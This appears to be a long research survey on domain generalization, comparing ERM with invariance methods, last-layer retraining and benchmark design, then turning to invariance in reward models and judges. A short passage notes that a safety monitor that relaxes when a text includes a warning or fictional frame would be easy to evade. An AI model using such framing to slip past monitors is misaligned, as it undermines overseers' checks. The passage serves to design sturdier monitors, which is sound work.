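DomainBed's networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this leaks test information, because several of the "unseen" environments also consist of photographs. On Office-Home, training only the final layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network gave 65.5%, so most of the accuracy came from ImageNet pretraining. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs, training only the final layer gave 45.9% and training the whole network gave 77.1%.

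Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with networks pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets for four of the ten methods they ranked.

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining (%) | ResNet-50, unlabelled pretraining (%) | Vision transformer, unlabelled pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
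| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

IRM's deficit shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. Much of the earlier gap again came from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. In the new runs on the same type of network, IRM scored 39.1% and ERM 39.3%. Yu and colleagues had also tripled the number of training steps on DomainNet because training had not converged before, so IRM may have scored poorly in the earlier runs partly because it learns slowly.

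CORAL beat ERM by more than a point in two of the three columns, so the one-point limit DomainBed found does not always hold. But SWAD, which has no invariance penalty, clearly did best. It looks for flat minima, regions where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the training error.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) have since extended the comparison to data that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks on six datasets of video, sound, text and machine vibrations. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods, choosing hyperparameters on the training environments only. They report that the specialized methods offer "only marginal improvements" and that none is consistently best.

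Their tables are somewhat more favorable to the methods. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. In recognizing actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, the best reached 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. In judging sentiment, the gap was only a percentage point. But the rankings changed between tasks. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, below ERM.

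IRM was not among the eight, but one of them, JAT, uses adversarial training to remove information about the environment. With several training environments, JAT's average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of dataset and input type. Even so, JAT reached only 70.9% on motor faults, while a model trained on the target conditions reached 99.9%.

### Do the benchmarks contain the problem?

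The main objection to this evidence is that ERM may have won because the tests did too little to penalize reliance on shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If one trains many models and plots their accuracy on ordinary test data against their accuracy in a new environment, the points often lie close to a rising line. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the models relied on harmful shortcuts, because a model that exploits a shortcut more fully should do better on ordinary data and worse in the new environment.

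Their explanation is that most benchmarks contain no shift that makes the shortcuts harmful. They call these benchmarks misspecified, because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation reverses in the new environment or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

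A small calculation shows how weak that is. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An animal's shape and its background each give a noisy signal, with mean $y$ and variance 1 in training. The best predictor in training adds the two signals. In a new environment, the background signal has mean $my$ instead. This predictor is then right with probability $F\big((1+m)/\sqrt2\big)$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. A predictor using only shape is right with probability $F(1)$.

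| Background signal $m$ in the new environment | Shape and background (%) | Shape only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 92 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 87 | 84 |
| 0 | 76 | 84 |
| −1 | 50 | 84 |

The invariant predictor outperforms ERM only if $m$ is below about 0.41. A benchmark in which the background loses 40% of its signal has a real distribution shift and spurious feature, but ERM is still the better predictor on it.

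Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives an example of a model relying on a spurious correlation. The model was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an excellent clue in ordinary test images, but the model can miss the condition in patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. The account reports that spurious correlations were also a concern in the CivilComments text data, so the problem is not confined to images.

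If shortcuts rarely do harm in data from real hospitals and cameras, one could argue that they rarely do harm in practice and that ERM is the sensible choice. Whether this is right depends on whether the average results hide cases where shortcuts do harm.

### Subsets that averages hide

Suppose 70% of patients in a new hospital resemble the training data and 30% lack the usual shortcut. A model that relies less on the shortcut is right on 78% of the first group and 60% of the second. A model that relies on it more is right on 90% and 45%. The second model is more accurate overall, by 76.5% to 72.6%, although it does much worse on the patients who lack the shortcut.

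Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters, and recorded which of the $d$ examples from the new environment each model classified correctly. The method then looks for a subset of about $S$ examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy do worse:

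$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\,\big(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each example. The correlation is across models, between each model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on the selected examples, with both accuracies rescaled. The second term keeps the subset's size near $S$. To guard against chance, the researchers measured the final correlation on models they had not used in the search.

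The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Examples in the new environment | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
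| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. It stayed positive in randomly chosen subsets. It was near zero for the examples that most models got wrong, so the method does not just collect hard or mislabelled cases. The effect weakened but did not vanish when the search and the check used models from different architecture families.

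These results show that a positive correlation does not mean shortcuts are harmless. They are weaker evidence that shortcuts cause the correlation to turn negative. The search selects examples because they produce a negative correlation, and that mixture of patients may never occur at a real hospital. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation negative. It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. In the X-rays, one group of conditions of the lung's lining was somewhat more frequent, at 68% compared with 61% overall. For the ordinary photographs, AI-generated descriptions were inconsistent.

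Vision-language models that had not been trained on the task did not show the reversal, and their correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of pictures may be equally new to such a model, or it may have seen both in pretraining.

### What survives of the case against invariant methods

If the objection is right, ERM's wins on most of DomainBed and WILDS are weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a harmful shortcut. They still show that invariance penalties are not a general way to improve accuracy under distribution shift. The objection also doesn't apply to the theoretical failures, which occur in problems where the spurious feature's correlation with the label does reverse.

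Choosing hyperparameters is harder on a well-specified benchmark, because higher accuracy in the training environments is no guide to accuracy in the new one. The usual selection method therefore fails where an invariant method would be useful. Colored MNIST is such a benchmark by construction, and IRM's advantage there disappeared when researchers could not use the test data to choose hyperparameters. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend other selection criteria, according to Stanford HAI.

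The obvious way to choose the strength of an invariance penalty is by accuracy on a few examples in which the shortcut is reversed. Anyone who has such examples can also train on them, and the experiment with a fourth colour environment suggests that this helps ordinary methods a great deal. The penalty would therefore be useful mainly when there are enough reversed examples to choose its strength but too few to train on. None of the large comparisons tested that case separately.

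## Why ordinary features with a better final layer often suffice

When a network trained with ERM classifies a cow on a beach as a camel, it may have no feature for the shape of a cow, or it may have a good one but give the background more weight in its final layer. IRM and most related methods retrain the whole network, which makes sense if the features are bad. If only the final layer's weights are bad, changing that layer would be enough, and much easier.

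### Refitting the final layer with test data

*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained a network with ERM on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They then fitted a new linear final layer on labelled examples from all the environments, including the test environment, and measured accuracy on other examples from the test environment. For comparison, they trained all the layers of a second network on the same data.

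With a new final layer on ERM's features, accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points over the best existing results. It usually came close to that of the fully trained network, though a gap of about 5 points remained in a few environments. The gain would have been small if ERM's features had lacked the necessary information. ERM must have contributed something useful, because the same procedure did not reliably work on the network's features from before ERM training. If a linear classifier could fit almost anything given enough features, it should have worked on those as well.

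The experiment shows that a good final layer exists for these features, but not how to find it from the training environments alone. The final layer was trained on labelled test data, which domain generalization does not allow. If someone can label a few examples from the new setting, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that refitting the final layer on them would work very well.

### Balancing the groups

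Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a similar conclusion using a practical method. Their main example was Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the background that is unusual for its type. Each combination of bird type and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

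They first checked whether ERM had learned to recognize the birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary pictures but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained without any birds on the unusual background scored 38.4% on ordinary pictures and 94% on grey ones.

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features and discards the final layer. It fits a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose shape indicates the right class 90% of the time and background 95%, the two err independently, and both classes are equally common. The best estimate of the log-odds is then

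$$\ln\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})}=\pm\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx\pm2.2\pm2.9,$$

with a plus sign for each clue that indicates a waterbird. When the clues conflict, the background wins. In a balanced set the background matches the class only half the time, so its term becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$ and shape decides. The features are the same in both cases.

The usual standard of comparison is group DRO, one of the methods in DomainBed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the training data as a mixture of groups. A small group hardly counts in ERM's average, so group DRO instead minimizes the error of the worst group $g$, whatever its size:

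$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid G=g\big].$$

In the example with cows and camels, minimizing the error in the worst training country did not help, because the background rule did well in both countries. Minimizing the error in the worst group, where a group is one animal on one background, favors the shape rule. The background rule misclassifies every cow on sand, so its worst-group error is 100%, compared with 30% for the shape rule.

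| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (is this celebrity blond?) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (is this comment toxic?) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

In CelebA the spurious feature is gender, and blond men make up only 1% of the training data. DFR roughly matched group DRO while using group labels only for the held-out data, instead of for the whole training set as group DRO does. But DFR lowered average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

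*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) attributed group DRO's success to learning robust features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the final layers of ERM and group DRO networks on balanced data (DFR). On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. With refitted final layers, specialized training beat ERM by at most one or two points on any of the six datasets, two of which were text. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from better final-layer weights on much the same features. The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. With a stronger pretrained network, ERM with a refitted final layer reached 97% on Waterbirds.

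### What these methods have and IRM lacks

DFR and group DRO use examples in which the spurious link is broken, and those examples are identified in the data. IRM uses environments in which the link is somewhat stronger or weaker, such as 80% and 90%, so it has to extrapolate from that difference to the case where the link disappears. Because DFR had better data, its success does not show that logistic regression is a better algorithm than IRM.

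*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence for this. Refitting the final layer gave a large improvement over ERM when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but none when the balance was the same. Earlier work had found that refitting helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that features of unseen examples are more varied than features of training examples, which would make a classifier fitted to them more robust, but their experiments did not support that explanation.

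Some versions of the method seem to manage without group labels, but Hill and colleagues conclude that they balance the groups implicitly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives held-out example $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model assigned to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ is adjustable. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p_i=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p_i=0.9$. If the model relies on backgrounds, the examples it gets wrong will mostly be birds in unusual places. But the method assumes that whatever ERM relies on is spurious, and the coloured digits of Lin and colleagues showed that this can be false.

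### Why ERM uses a shortcut it does not need

The calculation above assumed that shape is sometimes misleading, but in Waterbirds the bird always determines the label. A network that recognized birds perfectly would therefore not need the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why ERM uses the background anyway. Its theory concerns linear classifiers on given features, so it applies fairly directly to a final layer.

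One cause is geometric. Trained for long enough, such a classifier approaches the one with the smallest weights that still puts every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more examples takes larger weights, possibly because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the stable features that separate all the examples, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that separate only the minority in which the shortcut misleads. Since the minority is small, $w_{\min}$ is much shorter. It is then cheaper to let the shortcut handle most of the majority and use the stable features for the exceptions. If the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and $r=\lVert w_{\min}\rVert/\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, its weight satisfies

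$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac1r-1.$$

At $r=0.04$ the weight on the background is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin of a majority example by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. At $r=0.9$ the weight is at most 0.11.

The other cause is statistical and operates even when the geometry is harmless. Early in training, every example affects the weights about equally, so a spurious feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ gains weight in proportion to $2p-1$. Later steps should remove this weight, but by then most examples fit well and the steps are tiny. The feature's share of the output shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving its share at a thousand steps requires training to a million. To isolate this effect, the researchers copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the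 minority ten to one. This left the geometry unchanged, but the networks relied more on the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature in these tasks when neither cause is present. Balancing the groups counters both causes, because it makes $p$ one half and the minority as large as the majority.

### When refitting is not enough

A new final layer can only reweight the features it is given. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to balance the held-out and test sets.

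| Accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

DFR found many more of the cancers but raised many more false alarms among benign lesions without a patch. Its accuracy still differed by 13 to 18 points depending on whether there was a patch. Maps of what activated individual neurons suggested a reason. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, but DFR had also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a neuron can't recover information about the lesion when a patch is present. Le and colleagues caution that these maps may not be accurate and that results from one medical dataset may not hold elsewhere.

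Kirichenko and colleagues also found limits to refitting the final layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network classified by shape in 21% of cases. Refitting its final layer on pictures without their normal texture raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%. In another test, each picture had a simple digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, the researchers could identify the vehicle from the network's features much less accurately than was possible. When 1% of the training pictures were exceptions, they could identify the vehicle almost as accurately as possible.

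In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed how a small convolutional network learns stable and spurious features. They prove that ERM learns both together, and learns the spurious feature faster if it is more strongly linked to the label. IRMv1 did not learn new features in their analysis. With a strong penalty from the start, the network learned almost nothing. When IRMv1 was applied after enough ERM training, it strengthened the stable feature and weakened the spurious one. But if ERM had barely learned the stable feature, IRMv1 weakened that too.

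They therefore propose an extra stage before IRMv1. This stage repeatedly trains the network on examples it still gets wrong while preserving what it has learned. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 59.8% accuracy with frozen ERM features and 70.6% with features from the extra stage. In the version where shape predicts the label better than color does, the figures were 73.8% and 82.3%.

The difference was much smaller on realistic data. When Chen and colleagues refitted the final layer on data without the spurious link, the richer features improved on ERM's by at most 1.6 points across five WILDS datasets. On CivilComments, both kinds of feature reached 77.3% worst-group accuracy after refitting, compared with 55.5% for ERM with its original final layer. In these datasets, bad final-layer weights seem to have been a larger problem than missing features.

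### Adjusting for differences instead of erasing them

If the features are good enough, one can look for a better final layer without test labels. IRM discards any feature whose best weight changes between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' domain-adjusted regression (DARE) tries to correct the feature first. Suppose one hospital's scanner doubles a measurement and another's quadruples it. The best weights on the raw measurement then differ by a factor of two, so IRM would have to drop the measurement. Dividing the measurement by its standard deviation at each hospital makes the same weight right for both.

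DARE does this for all the frozen features at once. If $x$ is a feature vector, $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, and there are $k$ classes, it solves

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{softmax}\big(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf{1}\ \text{for every } e.$$

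The constraint requires the average feature vector of each environment to give every class the same probability, so that a shift in the average does not affect predictions. This seems likely to reduce accuracy where some environments contain many more cows than others, much as matching feature distributions does. For a new environment, DARE uses the average of the training adjustments. If unlabelled examples from that environment are available, it can compute the right adjustment from them, but in experiments this did not beat methods designed for domain adaptation.

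The table shows each method's average accuracy when it trains only a final layer on the same frozen ERM features. Reweighted ERM is ordinary training that gives each environment equal weight regardless of its size.

| Method | Office-Home (%) | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
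| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

IRM did badly on DomainNet when it trained the whole network, but it beats ERM there when it trains only the final layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that such methods help with linear prediction. But reweighted ERM matches IRM to within half a point on every dataset. IRM's objective also gives each environment equal weight, so the invariance penalty may contribute little to its gain. DARE's clearest advantage is on Office-Home, and it does not help on VLCS.

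A more radical alternative is to tell the model which environment it is in. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study domain-informed ERM (DI-ERM), which trains a predictor $f(x,m)$ on the input $x$ and a description $m$ of its environment. This should help when the right answer depends on the environment. Suppose half of all annotators call a sentence positive with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Any model that sees only the sentence, including an invariant one, is wrong half the time, while a model that also sees the type of annotator can be wrong only 20% of the time.

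One test of DI-ERM used sentences whose annotators often disagreed about the sentiment. Ordinary training reached 49.1% accuracy and IRM 48.1%. Adding the annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for facts such as age and region, and a detailed profile may come close to identifying the annotator. On Amazon reviews, where the added information was 20 other reviews by the same person, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

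In PACS, a dog has the same label in every style, so knowing the style should add little. Zhu and colleagues froze the features of large pretrained image models and trained only a linear classifier, with or without a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch".

| Frozen features | ERM (%) | DI-ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 |
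| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 |

The gains were smaller for the larger model in each family. Changing the features made far more difference than changing the training method, and ordinary training of one layer on the large CLIP model left almost no room for improvement. The pretraining data may have included many sketches and cartoons, though, so the result is weak evidence about settings that are new to these models.

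Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, argue that discarding unstable features is wasteful even when good stable ones are available. Let $X_s$ be the stable features and $X_u$ the unstable ones, here the raw brightness of a medical scan. If $X_u$ adds any information about the label $Y$ in environment $e$, then

$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s),$$

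where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. A predictor that uses only stable features therefore has a ceiling that the best predictor for each environment exceeds. However, that best predictor can differ from one environment to the next, and the inequality does not say how to find it for a new one.

Their practical method, MaskGen, marks organs and tumours in 3D scans. It gives a network both the raw scan and stable features from a frozen pretrained model. With ordinary training, the network relied mostly on the scan, so MaskGen hides randomly chosen inputs during training to make it use both. When the researchers trained on CT scans of blood vessels in the brain and tested on MRI, the overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 24.6 with ERM to 47.8 with MaskGen. Across six datasets, the gain over ERM ranged from 1.7 to 23.2 points. In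 validation tests, MaskGen also did better than training on the stable features alone, by 6 points on abdominal scans from a different imaging phase but by only half a point on the brain vessels.

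## Where presentation ends and substance begins

Colored MNIST adds colour to existing images of digits, so we know that colour has nothing to do with which digit an image shows. In ordinary text, however, the writer chooses length, tone and wording along with the content, so anyone who wants a score to ignore one of those three features must first decide that it does not matter.

Correlations in the data cannot show which features are presentation and which are substance. Eisenstein (2022) demonstrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with an artificial grammar that generates one-sentence reviews. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the verdict, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change any sentence's verdict. Suppose also that reviewers negate their adjectives half the time, writing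 "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". The word "delicious" is then equally common in positive and negative reviews and predicts nothing by itself, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious correlation in language requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Both are low for the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". The word "not" in a sentence that contradicts another has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a model must be able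 to detect "not" without treating every use of it as a contradiction. Invariance is therefore a sensible goal for the director's name but not for "not". They found that removing necessary features from a model's representation significantly hurt its performance.

### Five hard cases

Whether an attribute is irrelevant or necessary depends on the judgement that the score is supposed to express.

| Attribute | A judgement that may ignore it | A judgement that may not |
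|---|---|---|
| Length | Is the stated boiling time right? | Do the instructions include every step? |
| Confident tone | Is the diagnosis correct? | Does the answer convey how certain the diagnosis is? |
| A warning not to mix drain cleaner with bleach | Will the method clear the drain? | Is the answer safe to follow? |
| A fictional frame around a threatening letter | Could someone send this letter to a real person? | What does the user want help with? |
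| Translation | Is the arithmetic right? | Is the message polite enough to send? |

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers properties that do not depend on length, such as consistency and lack of toxicity, and "information mass", the amount of information, which usually grows with length. But a model judging correctness can use even the amount of information as a shortcut. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers about a picture. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

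Tone is harder to classify as presentation or substance. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested as judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, although the hedges did not affect correctness. That is an error if the score is meant to measure correctness. A score for honesty, however, should depend on tone and correctness together, because "I'm not sure" improves a wrong answer and weakens a well-supported one. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) adds that the words language models use to express certainty are an unreliable guide to how often they are right. A model's confident phrasing may therefore be of little use for estimating the risk of error, but it is still part of what the answer claims, and that claim may be false.

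A warning can make advice about drains safer, but it does not make instructions for a bomb any less usable. A monitor that became less strict whenever a text included a warning would be easy to evade. A reward model that ignored all warnings would rate careful and careless advice the same.

A fictional frame is some evidence of what a user wants, though anyone can add one. Someone who asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour wants something different from a novelist who needs one for a villain, but either letter could be sent. A monitor that screens requests may therefore need to take the frame into account, while one that checks whether the output is dangerous may need to ignore it.

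Even a good translation can shift meaning, because languages make different distinctions. German, for example, requires a choice between a formal and a familiar "you". A careless, word-for-word German translation of "you must not take this with alcohol" means "you don't have to take this with alcohol". *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* notes that expressions of uncertainty may mean different things in different languages, so a translation can change how sure a text sounds.

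A reward model usually combines many judgements in one number, so it probably cannot ignore any of these attributes altogether. A probe or monitor with one narrowly defined task has a better chance of doing so.

### Can rewriting settle the question?

Instead of listing attributes to ignore, a developer can stipulate invariance by example, with rewritten texts. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

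1. The developer can decide which judgement the score should express.
2. A person or a language model can rewrite a text so that everything relevant to that judgement stays the same.
3. Two texts that are the same in every relevant respect deserve the same score.
4. Any gap between the scores of a text and its rewrite is therefore an error, and training can remove it without losing anything of value.

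*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on this basis, holding that small transformations of the input should not change a model's output. The first premise is a choice, and the third is hard to dispute. The second is a factual claim with a good deal of evidence against it.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three commercial language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". Across the essays, the models' revisions moved the text further than the students' own revisions did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. This was measured by the distance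 between sentence embeddings, lists of numbers meant to represent meaning, which may partly reflect wording. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites that preserved meaning sometimes changed a language model's internal representations more than edits that altered the meaning.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. It estimates how much an attribute affects a reward model's score by asking GPT-4o to change only that attribute. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not matter. GPT-4o also corrected typing errors without being asked. One review full of typos scored −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, so comparing them would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the first letter. *RATE* therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, restoring the vowel, and compares the two rewrites with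 each other. Neither had typos and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the correct average effect of an attribute on the reward under two assumptions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Correcting typos fits these assumptions, but changing length may not, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. One of their examples also shows that the second rewrite does not always restore lost content. To make a review begin with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite produced "My ex-girlfriend". The reward hardly changed, although the review now described a former partner. Reber and colleagues acknowledge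 that the quality of such rewrites "has no ground truth" and remains a subjective judgement.

Some attributes may be impossible to change separately. *GENIE* (2026), which measures the novelty of stories, edited one feature of a story at a time and found that changing the plot, the social atmosphere or the perspective also disturbed other features.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ran into the same difficulty when they built training data for a reward model. They wanted neutral pairs, meaning two answers that differ in presentation but deserve a tie. They warn that paraphrasing an answer to make such a pair may change its content, and that paraphrases do not reflect the variety of presentation found in actual use. They also tried rewriting the worse of two answers to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style, but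 the match was imperfect.

Srivastava and colleagues settled on a method that takes two existing answers, without rewriting them, attaches an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If two recipes for boiled eggs appear under a question about tax law, neither helps, so the one with bullet points should not score higher. This avoids the objection to rewriting, but it also teaches the model less. By their account, the model learns to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, so it can still prefer them among relevant answers. Some differences also matter whatever the question is, such as an insult in one of the answers, and labeling that pair a tie teaches the model to overlook the insult.

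Imperfect rewrites still helped. Reward models trained with any of these neutral pairs were more robust than one trained without them, and the version with matched content did best on *reWordBench*.

The second premise is safest for mechanical edits, which in *reWordBench* include putting quotation marks around a whole text and adding spaces around punctuation. Srivastava and colleagues, who reconstructed the benchmark, say that such edits preserve meaning by construction, while paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back may not. Even a mechanical edit can matter to some judgements. One such edit adds the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program, which doesn't change what the program does but would bother anyone judging its readability. A developer can therefore require invariance to spacing at little risk, but invariance to length or tone depends on less reliable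 rewrites, such as paraphrases.

Software might be able to check the rewrites and discard the bad ones, but a perfect check would be hard to build. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for classification. If a measure of similarity always placed an input closer to others with the same label than to any with a different one, it could be used to classify any new input by finding the most similar labelled example. Building the measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task. Similarly, a program that could always determine whether two answers were equally correct could grade any answer by comparing it with one known to be right. The theorem applies only to a perfect measure, however, and a rough check might still catch most of the bad rewrites.

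### Over-invariance

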